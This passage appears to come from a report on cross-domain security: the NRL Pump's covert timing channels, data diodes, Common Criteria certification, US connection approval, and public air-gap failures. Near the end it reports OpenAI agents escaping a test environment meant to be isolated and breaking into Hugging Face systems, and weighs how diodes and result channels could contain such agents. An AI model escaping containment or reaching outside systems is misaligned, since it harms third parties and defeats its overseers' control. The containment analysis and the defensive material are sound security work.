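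Suppose malware tries to send a 1 by slowing the high side until the average delay rises from 10 to 20 milliseconds. A single delay of 14 milliseconds is about equally likely under either average, so the accomplice learns almost nothing from it. The accomplice could average many replies, but that takes longer. Sending the signal also slows the malware's own channel, and the moving average keeps later replies slow for a while.

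### What the Pump still leaks

Kang and Moskowitz estimated that the Pump reduces the worst-case rate from 1/*O* to 1/(*nO*), where *O* is the fixed reply time and *n* is the number of messages the buffer can hold. They assumed that the moving average covers at least *n* replies. If *O* is 1 millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits per second without the Pump, 10 with a 100-message buffer, and 1 with a 1,000-message buffer.

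The estimate comes from analyzing several attacks on the Pump. Malware could respond quickly to *m* messages so that the low side speeds up, then stop responding so that the buffer fills. A full buffer restores part of the original channel, because the low side's reply must wait for the high side to remove a message. But the malware needs at least 2*m* + 1 reply times to send one symbol this way. If it keeps the buffer full and sends more symbols, the high moving average makes each one slow and noisy.

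The malware could also ignore the buffer and signal only by changing the average. Kang and Moskowitz had not fully analysed this attack, so their bound was an informed estimate. They expected the same limit to hold and thought that combining attacks would not improve the rate by a factor of ten. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), who included Kang and Moskowitz, later modelled the networked version of the Pump in certain situations and derived an upper limit on its leak.

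Another defence is to increase the delays as the buffer fills. Kang and Moskowitz suggested basing them on twice the moving average when the buffer is 80% full and three times the average when it is 90% full. This makes the buffer less likely to fill but cannot remove the channel. If the high side stops taking messages, a buffer of any fixed size will eventually fill, and the low side will detect this.

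A low average rate can also be misleading. Moskowitz and Kang argued in *Covert Channels* that capacity, which measures how much a channel can carry per unit of time over a long period, was not enough on its own to judge the danger. If a channel's first bit takes one second, the next takes two, the next takes four, and so on, its long-run rate is zero. Yet it can carry ten bits in about 17 minutes, enough to identify one item on a list of 1,000.

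Other researchers looked for designs that were easier to control. Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues at the University of Arizona compared earlier protocols with a variant they called the Quantized Pump (*Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, 1997).

### From the algorithm to a product

The laboratory's two prototypes revealed problems that the mathematics had not covered. One ran on a computer with a specially evaluated secure operating system, and the other ran on an ordinary PC and delayed TCP's own acknowledgements. The PC version was more efficient, partly because the secure operating system kept its most trusted programs away from the network software, so data on that system had to pass through extra programs and queues.

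But the PC version could lose messages. TCP on the high computer may acknowledge a packet before the receiving program has stored it safely. The Pump would then delete its copy, and the message would be lost if the high computer crashed before storing it. The other prototype waited for a confirmation from the receiving software. Kang and colleagues concluded that the final Pump should do the same and run on custom hardware. They also found that writing every message to disk was too slow and considered using memory with backup power instead.

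Both versions needed programs called wrappers, which work much like the proxies around a diode. The low wrapper accepts data from an ordinary program and converts it into the Pump's format, and the high wrapper converts it back. Neither can weaken the Pump's protection of secrets, so a site can change them without another security review of the Pump.

Kang, Moskowitz and Lee (1996), in *A network pump*, extended the design to networks with many users, where it had to share capacity fairly and prevent one sender from filling all the buffers. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, added a list of approved connections. Without it, a program on the low side could try high addresses to find out which ones existed, or waste the Pump's resources by opening connections at random.

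Their design could also leak information outside normal operation. If the high connection fails, the Pump immediately sends all outstanding acknowledgements without the random delays, then a message ending the connection. Malware on the high side could deliberately break the connection to send a signal, though each break would leave an error in the log. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only normal operation, not connection setup or error recovery, and planned to examine those cases with a fuller prototype.

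The laboratory completed a hardware version in January 2004. It was a flat, rack-mounted box with separate processors for the low and high sides and a battery that let it save undelivered messages if the power failed. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck reported in *The Pump* that about 60 were in use and that the price for Defense Department customers was $3,000.

### Choosing between a diode and a Pump

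The Naval Research Laboratory regarded a diode as an extreme case of the Pump, in which the reply path has zero capacity. In practice, evaluating a diode is very different from evaluating a Pump.

| | Optical diode | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against leaks | No physical return path | Random delays limit a timing channel |
| Sender learns of a lost message | Only if someone reports it | Yes, from the missing acknowledgement |
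| High side stops working | Sender continues unaware | Buffer fills and sender stops |
| What evaluators must trust | The fibre layout and the light sensor | Hardware, software, delay algorithm and recovery procedures |

Stevens thought a diode might not need a formal evaluation, and that a Pump would be significantly harder to evaluate. Certifiers later gave some diodes their highest grade, according to Chan and Zhou. For the Pump, the Naval Research Laboratory planned to trace the evidence from written requirements through diagrams and simulations to the program code, formally proving some parts and testing others. The Pump's delays also have to be unpredictable, because an accomplice who could predict them could subtract them and recover the signal.

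A diode suits a stream of sensor readings, because the next reading soon replaces a lost one. A single missing change can make a database copy wrong, so its owner has more reason to want acknowledgements. But the owner must then accept a slow leak through them, and even at 10 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 26 seconds.

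## Certifying devices and approving connections, 1985 to 2017

Stevens expected evaluators to find a diode easier to check than a Pump. But checking the device is only one of three decisions required before a classified network may depend on it. People often confuse the three because all are called "approval".

In product certification, an independent laboratory checks a single device against its maker's written claims. In cross-domain solution (CDS) testing, assessors examine the diodes, filters, servers and settings as a complete system, and other testers try to break in. In accreditation, now usually called authorization, a responsible official considers one installation, including the site and the networks around it, and accepts the remaining risk. A diode can therefore be certified without any official having accepted it on a network.

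### How the Common Criteria grade a product

In 1985, the US Department of Defense issued a standard for certifying computer systems, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Its grades ran from D to A1, and each higher grade generally required both more security features and more thorough checking. The Common Criteria, which the United States, Canada and several European countries drew up in the 1990s, separated the requirements for security features from those for checking.

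Under the Common Criteria, the maker writes a security target, a document that identifies the exact product and lists the threats it should resist, the maker's assumptions about its surroundings, and what the product must do. A laboratory then checks the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) records how thorough the check was.

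| Level | Official title |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested |

"Formal" here means written in mathematical notation. "Semiformal" means written in a restricted notation with defined meanings, such as a standard type of diagram. A plus sign after the level means that the evaluators checked something beyond the level's usual requirements.

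The Dutch company Fox-IT wrote two security targets for its diode in 2010. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode* (Gedrojc, 2010), from January, was written for EAL4+, and *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Gedrojc, 2010), from June, was written for EAL7+. A higher level requires more evidence that a device works but doesn't add protection. The one-way link does the same job at either level, though the maker has to supply far more proof at EAL7.

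### What level 7 demands

*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023), Fox's later target, lists every requirement. The developer must state the security policy as a mathematical model, describe the product's functions completely and partly in formal notation, and produce a formal high-level design. The developer must then map the whole implementation to the design and show that the internal structure is as simple as possible.

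Testing must extend to the implementation itself, and evaluators independently run the complete set of tests. They also search methodically for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker might use. Other requirements cover the security of the development site, control of design files and tools, delivery to the customer, and the repair of flaws found later.

The work grows quickly with the complexity of the product. Fox's policy has two subjects, Upstream and Downstream, and two rules: information may flow from Upstream to Downstream, and it may not flow back. That policy can be written mathematically in one line. A guard needs a rule for every field of every message type, as well as software to interpret the files. The consultancy Corsec's *Everfox Data Guard Now Common Criteria Evaluated* reports an EAL4+ evaluation for one guard under Italy's certification scheme. Guards and diodes do different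 jobs, so the lower level does not make the guard a worse choice.

Even at level 7, a proof applies only to the model of the device. The claim that the device itself behaves like the model rests on the mapping, the tests and the evaluators' inspection.

### One diode's claims and assumptions

The Fox diode is a single unit in an aluminium case, with no software, firmware, memory or programmable logic. As in Stevens's diode, light carries the data to the downstream network over a single fibre. Data cannot return because the downstream port cannot turn light into an electrical signal. The diode comes in 1 and 10 gigabit per second versions, which differ only in speed.

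van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh claim two things for it. Information on the downstream side stays confidential from the upstream side, and the downstream side cannot alter anything upstream. A customer normally needs only one of these. The claims depend on three assumptions:

- The only connection between the two networks is one or more of these diodes, all pointing the same way.
- The site stores and operates the diode under the stricter of the two networks' physical security rules.
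- Nobody on the downstream side can control its power supply through the downstream network.

The power supply matters because the diode sends a carrier signal back to the upstream network so that ordinary equipment will accept the connection. If malware downstream could switch the power off and on, someone upstream could read data from the carrier disappearing and returning, even with the optical path working correctly. At one bit every ten seconds, a 256-bit key would leak in about 43 minutes.

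A typical two-way CDS violates the first assumption by design, because it has a diode in each direction. Each diode still works as the laboratory verified, but the certificate no longer supports the claim that secrets cannot leave.

The physical requirement also covers the diode's storage and transport, and the certified claims no longer apply if a customer departs from the user guidance. Fox sends that guidance separately from the device, over a secure electronic channel.

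### What the certificate leaves out

The evaluation does not cover the proxies on either side of the diode. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh suggest using the diode to bring in files and email, but its level 7 certificate is not evidence that the proxies deliver them reliably or resist attack.

The certificate also does not cover the content of the data. The only listed threat is a person or process downstream sending data to the upstream side, so an infected email attachment could come in without violating the certified policy. Delivery is not covered either, so a diode that dropped half its packets would still enforce both rules.

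Chan and Zhou wrote that data diodes are the only devices to have received EAL7, which is probably too strong a claim. Some evidence fits it. The manufacturer Arbit reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security gave its diode EAL7+, so Fox's diode is not the only one at that level, and the Everfox guard is rated three levels lower. But Chan and Zhou supply no list of certified products, and a few examples cannot show that no other kind of device has reached EAL7. The Common Criteria do not reserve the level for diodes, so a small chip component or a very small operating system might also be simple enough to qualify. Level 7 is practical for products that do very little, such as diodes.

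### Two processes for connecting US networks

Even with a certified diode, an official must still decide whether to join two networks. The risk extends beyond one site, because an attacker who enters a shared Secret network at one base may reach the others. An Assistant Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum on "Secret and Below Interoperability" (SABI) in March 1997 and reaffirmed it in May 1998. SABI became the name of the process for approving connections between Secret networks and less sensitive ones. A parallel process, Top Secret and Below Interoperability (TSABI), handled connections to Top Secret intelligence networks.

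*Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, by the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, describes the later forms of SABI and TSABI. Under SABI, the government's cross-domain management office supplied the assessors, a technical advisory board made a recommendation, and a Defense Department working group decided. Under TSABI, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied certifiers for the site, and the advisory board issued the authorization, although each intelligence agency had its own variant. The government has since retired both labels.

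The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies often bought similar equipment. In March 2007, their chief information officers chartered a joint office, the Unified Cross Domain Management Office, which became the Unified Cross Domain Services Management Office in March 2014. By 2015, its duties included setting common test procedures, writing the criteria for certifying laboratories and developing the model that officials use to judge risk. It also kept the baseline list of tested systems that agencies could deploy and a "sunset" list of those they should replace. According to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), the NSA's present office formally took over in February 2019, after two years of operation.

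### Instruction 8540.01

The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (Instruction 8540.01, 2015) contains the main rules for defence networks. It cancelled the two SABI memoranda and made cross-domain approval part of the Risk Management Framework, the department's general procedure for approving computer systems. Connections to Top Secret intelligence networks must also follow the Director of National Intelligence's rules.

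An organisation that wants a connection first goes to its cross-domain support office, which may conclude that the connection is unnecessary. If it is needed, the department prefers an existing shared service. The next choices are to use another organisation's working system or install one from the baseline list. The last choice is a modified or new system.

The Department of Defense also dealt with the cascade problem, in which separate links form a path that nobody approved. Data may pass from a high network down through a series of lower ones only if an isolated device enforces the rules for each transfer. The department suggested using different products at different boundaries, such as one between unclassified and Secret and another between Secret and Top Secret, so that an attacker who found a flaw in one would need a second flaw to get further.

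Transfers on removable media follow a shorter approval process. The authorizing official of the military service or agency can permit them or delegate the decision to someone of at least a colonel's rank. Only designated staff may make the transfers, and they must account for and mark the media. Different people could therefore approve moving the same document between the same two networks, depending on whether it went through a guard or on a disk.

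### Choosing the security controls

The system's owner must select security controls, which are specific safeguards that assessors can check, starting with Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSI 1253). The owner rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, and the ratings determine a starting set of controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. The owner then applies an overlay, an additional set of choices for cross-domain solutions, and adjusts the result for the site.

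The most relevant control, AC-4 (Information Flow Enforcement), requires a system to enforce approved rules about where information may go, both within the system and between connected systems. Four of its enhancements add more specific requirements that correspond closely to the devices already described.

| Enhancement | Requirement | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4(7), one-way flow mechanisms | Hardware enforces a single direction | Stevens's optical diode |
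| AC-4(9), human reviews | A person reviews specified kinds of traffic | The ACCAT Guard's watch officer |
| AC-4(14), policy filter constraints | Filters accept only formats whose structure and content the rules fully define | The ship's position report |
| AC-4(15), detection of unsanctioned information | The system searches for specified forbidden information and blocks it | A "dirty word" list |

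Each organisation must fill in blanks in these controls, specifying the forbidden information for AC-4(15) and the conditions that call for a reviewer for AC-4(9). A guard that searches for ten code names and one that searches for ten thousand can both satisfy AC-4(15). An assessor can confirm that a guard applies its list correctly without establishing that the list is a good one.

Officials have updated parts of this structure since 2015. Adam dates the current overlay to February 2023 and lists Revision 5 of SP 800-53, whereas Instruction 8540.01 refers to Revision 4. The instruction has had only administrative changes, made in August 2017. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) still relies on the instruction's authority. The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, kept by CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, includes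 no replacement for the instruction in its entries from January 2024 to August 2026.

### Who signs

Approval under the 2015 instruction requires several decisions by different people. The "working group" in the table is the Defense Information Assurance/Security Accreditation Working Group, which includes representatives from across the department. The "risk committee" is the Information Security Risk Management Committee, which can delegate decisions to the working group.

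| Stage | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which system would meet the need? | Working group, on the technical advisory board's recommendation |
| Laboratory test, if the technology is new or changed | Does it meet its requirements away from live networks? | Assessors at a certified laboratory; the NSA conducts or oversees attack tests |
| Interim authorization | May the site connect it for testing? | Working group or risk committee |
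| Site test | Does it work securely in its real surroundings? | Assessors |
| Authorization to operate | Is the risk to this system acceptable? | The system's authorizing official |
| Cross-domain authorization | Is the risk to the whole department acceptable? | Working group or risk committee |
| Approval to connect | May the connection use the shared network? | The network's provider |

Before the site test begins, the owner must deal with every high-risk finding from the laboratory. Lesser findings can remain if the owner records them in a plan with agreed actions. An authorized system can therefore have known weaknesses, which the authorizing official has judged tolerable for its mission.

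Under the instruction, the authorization to operate and the cross-domain authorization are separate, and the authorizing official signs first. Owl Cyber Defense treats them as two names for the same thing. The separation matters because that official is responsible for one system, while a bad connection could harm users of other systems who had no part in the decision. The department-wide authorization lasts up to three years.

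In an emergency, the chair of the working group can grant a connection interim approval, within 24 to 48 hours if necessary. The chair must first consult the offices affected and, if the connection is high-risk, a more senior official. The full group then considers the case through the usual process. The interim approval shows that the need was urgent and that nobody consulted had objected, which is much weaker evidence than a completed set of tests.

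### Using an approved system somewhere else

Suppose officials have approved a guard that sends a ship's position reports from a Secret network to an unclassified one, and a second base wants the same guard for the same reports. The second base can reuse the laboratory results, because the Department of Defense does not want assessors to repeat tests whose conditions have not changed. It still needs a site test, because its network may have weaker protection or connect to different networks, and it needs its own authorization.

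If the first base also wants its guard to carry maintenance photographs, the guard needs a new filter, even though the hardware and networks stay the same. The test results for position reports do not apply to images, so the guard goes back to the laboratory for tests of the affected controls, followed by a new decision on the risk.

The department allows one authorization to cover many copies when they are alike, as they may be in vehicles or training systems. Each copy must serve the same mission, use the same hardware, software and settings, pass the same types of data through the same filters, connect the same classifications of network, and face the same level of risk. The owner has to prove this to the working group, which sets a maximum number of copies. The owner then tracks each copy by serial number and location, and the copies must be revalidated every year.

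Owl also says that accreditation for ordinary installations usually covers only one specific type of implementation. A vendor's statement that the US government has "approved" its guard is therefore incomplete without the site, the data and the direction of flow.

### Checks after approval

After the assessors leave, staff install patches, add users and adjust filters to stop complaints about rejected messages. The authorizing official must therefore review the system every year and confirm that the site still needs the connection. Inspectors must visit at least once in the first year and every three years after that, mainly to check that the site's own assessments are accurate. The NSA can also conduct or oversee exercises in which a team imitates a real attacker. Anyone who finds a connection operating without approval must report it immediately as an actual or possible compromise of the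 information.

Attack tests can reveal flaws in a device but cannot prove that none remain. Laboratory tests also cannot show whether staff are still carrying out the human review that an approved procedure depends on. Scott Smith observed that most sites use two reviewers to reduce inconsistent judgements, but often skip the review of upward traffic because it is slow.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well sites follow these rules. Inspectors record their findings in a repository on the department's Secret network, and intelligence networks have separate inventories. The public therefore cannot use those records to count how many connections inspectors examined, found unapproved or ordered sites to disconnect.

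## Failures on isolated networks, 2008 to 2026

Governments keep their inspection records secret, so the public learns about failures from occasional official admissions, court cases and the work of security companies. In most known cases, data went around the boundary on something a person carried. A few sources describe faults in the boundary equipment or in how a site might set it up. In other cases, the network had a working connection that its owners had not treated as a way out.

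### The 2008 infection of US military networks

In 2008, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) spread through classified and unclassified US military networks. The Pentagon kept the incident secret until August 2010, when Associated Press (2010) reported on an article about it by Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn. Lynn wrote that the code came from a flash drive and reached a network run by US Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East. The Center for Homeland Defense and Security dates the event to October 2008 and repeats his explanation that someone in the region had used the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

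The military already had guards between some of its networks, but a guard checks only the data that passes through it. An approved link for bringing data in might have removed the need for the drive. A diode alone would still have let an infected file in, so the link would also have needed filters, and commanders would still have had to stop people using drives.

The military banned removable storage and later lifted the ban, according to Threatpost. The clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*.

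The extent of the harm is less clear. Lynn wrote only that data "could be transferred" to servers under foreign control, while Threatpost stated that data had gone there. The worm would still have needed a way out of the classified network. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but Brookings reported that insiders doubted this. Threatpost described the worm as a variant of an older one that copied itself whenever someone plugged in an infected drive, so an accidental infection is also plausible.

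### Manning's copies from the Secret network

In early 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from the military's Secret network, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables. She had permission to read them. She wrote files to a rewritable disc, carried them out and sent them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison in 2013, and President Obama shortened the sentence in 2017.

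No guard checked the disc, and once she had removed it, the computer could not enforce the second Bell–LaPadula rule.

A guard with a human reviewer would probably have noticed the volume of cables, since reading them all at one minute each would have taken about two years of full-time work. The Department of Defense later disabled writing to removable media on most computers on the Secret network. In October 2011, Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats.

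In Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit of the Indian Air Force said that adversaries turn to insiders because India's defence networks are air-gapped. He said that some technical and institutional measures were in place but did not explain how the networks were separated.

### Espionage and sabotage by USB drive

An outsider can also use a staff member's drive without that person's knowledge. *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), by the security company ESET, describes two campaigns by the espionage group GoldenJackal. The group used tools for reaching air-gapped computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. It used a different set against a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024.

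At the embassy, one program delivered malware to the isolated computer on USB drives, and another collected files to steal, according to The Record's *State-backed ‘GoldenJackal’ hackers deploy new tools against government entities*. Neither ESET nor The Record mentions a guard or diode at the embassy.

Other groups have built similar tools. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, analysed malware that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and linked to North Korea. The malware uses removable drives to carry commands to an isolated computer and bring back the results. Park named no organisation whose air gap the group had crossed, so his analysis is evidence of what the tools can do but not of a successful theft.

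A drive carried back and forth works as a slow two-way connection, though it is fast by the standards of covert channels. A drive that takes out one gigabyte of stolen files a day averages about 93,000 bits per second, while the US target for covert channels is one bit per second.

Removable media can also bring in malware built for sabotage. Stuxnet, a worm that researchers found in 2010, spread on USB drives and targeted one particular industrial control system. Most of the computers it infected were in Iran. An outward diode would have stopped commands from arriving over the network, but not malware on a drive plugged into a machine on the protected side.

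### Infected drives in the Japanese army

Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force, separates an open system that can connect to the internet from a closed system that cannot. Staff often use USB drives to move data between the two. In February 2025, someone at the Middle Army headquarters noticed that a computer had become slow and found malware on the USB drive plugged into it.

*隨身碟藏中國病毒 自衛隊系統遭侵入1年未察覺*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, relays an investigation by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which had obtained internal army documents. Six of a batch of eight USB drives contained the same malware. Staff had connected them to more than 50 of the headquarters' roughly 480 computers, nearly half of them on the closed system, which handles orders to units. The headquarters had excluded USB drives from its virus scans, so nobody noticed the malware for almost a year.

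The drives moved data between the two systems as a cross-domain solution would, but without its filters. The reports don't mention a guard or diode between the systems. The army said the malware had not affected its systems. In June 2026 the defence minister said much the same, but admitted a gap in the rules on virus checks. The ministry was tightening its controls on buying computers and software, according to HK01's *日媒：中國USB「手指」藏病毒 潛伏日本防衛系統一年*.

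Nobody has established where the drives came from. The documents Nikkei obtained indicated that the headquarters received them from Ishikawa Prefecture during earthquake relief work in March 2024. In September 2026, the army said that a service member had brought in an infected drive and that it could not determine how the drive had been obtained, according to Jiji Press' *Malware-Infected USB Brought in by GSDF Member*. A Chinese espionage group had used the same malware before. But the drives were cheap counterfeits, and the army's cyber unit believed that similar ones were widely sold online, so the headquarters may not have been deliberately targeted.

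### A flaw in the software beside a diode

Published flaws in cross-domain products are much harder to find than cases involving USB drives. *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014), an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes one in the proxy software sold with the Fox diode. A researcher at the security company HelpAG found that an attacker could trick an administrator's browser into changing the proxy's settings, including who had administrative rights.

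The diode itself was unaffected, and data could still flow in only one direction. For example, if an electricity company used the product to send readings from its safety systems to a dispatching office, an attacker on the office network might take control of the receiving proxy and stop the readings from arriving. The attacker still could not send a command to the safety systems.

CISA scored the flaw 4.3 out of 10 and recorded an effect only on availability (whether the service keeps working). That may understate the danger to the office, because someone with administrative control of a proxy might also be able to alter what it delivers. CISA knew of no public attack tool for the flaw and thought an attack would be difficult because an administrator would have to open a malicious file.

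Fox-IT fixed the flaw in a new version. Customers had to reinstall the software, and Fox-IT advised them to change all their passwords. The flaw was in the part of the product that the later level 7 evaluation left out.

### Wrong settings and accidental spills

A data spill happens when sensitive information reaches a network not approved to hold it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists accidents by authorised users among the main threats to a cross-domain solution, along with administrators who choose the wrong settings or fail to install patches. It gives no examples from real sites, but the ship's position report from the first guards shows how such a mistake could happen.

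The guard in that example sends any report with remarks to a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer complains about the workload, and an administrator changes the rule to pass remarks that contain no forbidden words. The next report includes "engine trouble, speed reduced", which contains no forbidden word, so the guard releases the ship's condition to the port authority. The software has worked correctly and the laboratory tests are still accurate for the old rule, so only a review of the change would have caught the mistake.

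Some faults begin in the systems that support a guard. The Australian guidance lists timekeeping, monitoring and user accounts among the possible targets. The example guard replaces the time in each report with the hour on its own clock, so an attacker who altered the clock could falsify the time in every released report. The log entries would also have the wrong times, making them harder to match with events elsewhere.

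A guard can also fail in a way that lets data through. If a filter crashes, traffic should stop. Under the Australian guidance, designers should ensure that no single component's failure exposes the high side. Testers can check this by stopping each filter in turn and confirming that nothing passes. However, stopping traffic at every crash interrupts the site's work, and an administrator under pressure could be tempted to bypass the filter.

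### A diode test at a nuclear research centre

Australia's nuclear science organisation uses a data diode at its research reactor so that scientists working with the neutron beams can receive readings from the reactor's control system, but nothing can travel back to it. In *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*, Gleeson and Donovan describe building a laboratory copy from spare parts and then looking for ways to defeat its protection.

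Their diode used one optical fibre, like the one Stevens built. They found that ordinary network equipment treats a one-way link as a fault. Two fibre ports normally negotiate a speed before they exchange data, which is impossible without a return path, so the engineers switched that feature off. They also had to disable a function that shuts down any link working in only one direction. A technician who restored the normal settings would stop the diode from delivering data but would not create a return path.

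They also specified that the extra transceiver that supplies the carrier signal should sit on the sending side or take its power from equipment there. This prevents the same kind of return channel that Fox's assumption about power supplies rules out.

Gleeson and Donovan demonstrated that a device hidden inside a computer on the protected side of a data diode could accept input from an outsider by a separate route. If the outsider also controlled the receiving network, they could get replies through the diode's legitimate output, which completed a two-way connection. The diode still carried data only outward, but the assumption that no other input could reach the protected side was false.

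This was a laboratory demonstration, not a break-in at the reactor. It depended on two lapses by the facility in the scenario, which trusted a newly delivered computer and left a user permanently logged in. But it directly tests the first assumption in Fox's security target, that diodes are the only connection between the two networks.

Inspecting the diode cannot confirm that assumption. A site has to check the rest of the protected network, which includes comparing new computers with an approved parts list, opening them before installation and looking for unauthorised radio equipment. It also has to lock unattended sessions, control deliveries and repeat the checks when technicians add or replace parts. Gleeson and Donovan noted that the hidden device would also threaten a completely disconnected network, so air-gapped sites need the same checks.

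### Isolation with a connection left open

Organisations sometimes call a network isolated when it only lacks a direct connection to the internet. In June 2026, the security company Sygnia described an intrusion into such a network by a group it calls Velvet Ant, which it links to China. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the attackers began with internet-facing computers and moved through the organisation's other systems until they reached the protected segment. *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, reports that the attackers had kept their access for up to ten years.

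Neither Mitchell nor ThaiCERT mentions a guard or diode on the path. The intrusion resembles the cascade problem. The protected segment had no direct cable to the internet, but an administrator who traced every connection from it to its neighbours, and from those neighbours outward, would have found the route.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation left a test environment that the company had meant to isolate and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The environment had a two-way software link for obtaining software packages, and no diode controlled the boundary.

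### Would a diode have prevented the July 2026 case?

Ankita Dutta, a marketing manager at OPSWAT, argued in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* that a diode-based design would have blocked the incident "at every stage." OPSWAT sells diodes, so her claim needs checking against what a diode can do.

The direction of the link matters most. OpenAI needed to stop the agents acting on outside systems, so a diode would have had to let data flow only into the test environment. In Dutta's main design, a one-way link brings approved software to a package store inside the environment, and the agents have no route out.

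But the first product she recommends works in the opposite direction, sending operational data out of a protected network and letting nothing back in. That suits a power station, but around a test environment it would protect the agents from the internet while leaving them a channel to the outside. Her description of diodes that leave "no reverse path in either direction" is also misleading, because a diode always leaves one direction open.

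With an inward diode as the only connection, several services would stop or change:

| Service | Effect of an inward diode | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a package on request | Stops, because the request cannot leave | A store of packages chosen in advance |
| Using a model on servers outside | Stops, because the results of its actions cannot return to it | Run the model inside the environment |
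| Live monitoring from outside | Stops | Put the monitoring staff and equipment inside |
| Collecting test results | Stops | Carry them out, or add a separate checked link |
| Sending an order to shut down | Still works, but no confirmation returns | Keep an operator or a power switch on site |

A store of packages is the easiest replacement, although staff must predict what each test will need or send a new batch when something is missing. Running the model inside would be much more expensive if the company normally serves it from a large shared cluster. Researchers would also need a way to get the results out.

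A separate outward link could carry those results under strict rules. If the test has 1,000 tasks and the guard allows only a pass or a fail for each, the whole report contains 1,000 bits. Agents could still misuse those bits, but not to operate a computer elsewhere. Full transcripts would be far more useful to researchers, but they would be far harder to check because free text could hide data in a permitted file. The computer receiving them would also need protection against malicious content.

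Dutta also suggests keeping sensitive source data in a protected zone and sending only approved copies into the AI environment. This would help OpenAI protect its own data, but it would not have protected the data at Hugging Face, which was on another company's servers. Hugging Face could not simply put an outward diode in front of its service, because users need to sign in, request particular files and upload new ones.

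Dutta's claim therefore holds for one design, in which the model and everything it needs are inside the isolated network and an inward diode is the only connection. An air gap with the software loaded beforehand would have blocked the same network route, but a diode would have let staff keep adding software without carrying drives in. Dutta does not show that OpenAI could have run the same evaluation under those conditions, or what it would have cost.

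### Why public cases are a poor measure of guards

Most of these cases involve hand-carried media or an ordinary network connection, and none is a confirmed failure of a guard on a classified network. The lack of confirmed cases doesn't show that guards rarely fail, because agencies seldom publish such failures.

Even the cases that became public often took a long time to do so. The US military kept the 2008 infection secret for almost two years. Japan's army found its infected drives in February 2025 but did not announce the discovery, which a newspaper revealed in June 2026. CISA first released its advisory on the Fox proxy through a restricted portal. The July 2026 intrusion became public sooner. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its models' role five days later.

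Security companies can find some failures more easily than others. They can study malware from customers' computers and recognise the same tools at several sites, but when data is wrongly released through a guard, the only evidence may be in the owner's logs. If someone hid the data in a permitted message, the log may show an ordinary approved transfer, and the owner may not know that anything went wrong.

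Differences in disclosure could greatly distort a count of public cases. If outsiders learned of half of all failures involving carried drives but only 1% of those involving guards, then 20 drive failures and 100 guard failures would appear in public as ten drive failures and one guard failure. Drives would seem to fail ten times as often as guards, even though guards had failed five times as often as drives.

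Even a complete list of failures would not show which route is safer, because it would not include the number of successful transfers. In the same invented example, 20 failures in 10,000 transfers by drive is a rate of one in 500. Guards would have more failures, 100, but among ten million messages, a rate of one in 100,000. The harm from each failure would also matter, since one drive can hold far more than a short message. Governments have not published the numbers of transfers, failures and losses needed for this comparison.

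## Stricter requirements for guards, 2018 to 2026

Governments have not published how often guards fail, but since 2018 the US government has been rewriting the rules for building them under a strategy called Raise the Bar. The NSA, which runs it, says the aim is to help designers keep up with new threats. The strategy covers every cross-domain solution (CDS) that protects US classified information and every one sold for export.

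### What Raise the Bar requires

With older guards, such as the Standard Mail Guard, each site chose its own filters. Raise the Bar sets requirements for the design, testing and use of the whole system. The NSA revises them every year to account for new threats, new technology and newly found weaknesses, according to Adam, so a product that met one edition may fall short of a later one.

Only people with access to Intelink, a restricted US government network, can read the full requirements. The usual public summary has four rules for filters. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends similar measures in public guidance.

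- **Redundant.** More than one filter guards against each danger, so a single failure does not open the boundary.
- **Always invoked.** Every item goes through every required filter, with no exceptions for trusted senders or busy periods.
- **Independently implemented.** The filters use different code, and in larger systems different operating systems, so they are unlikely to share a flaw.
- **Impossible to bypass.** The layout leaves no route around a filter. The guard must also decrypt encrypted traffic, because a filter cannot check what it cannot read.

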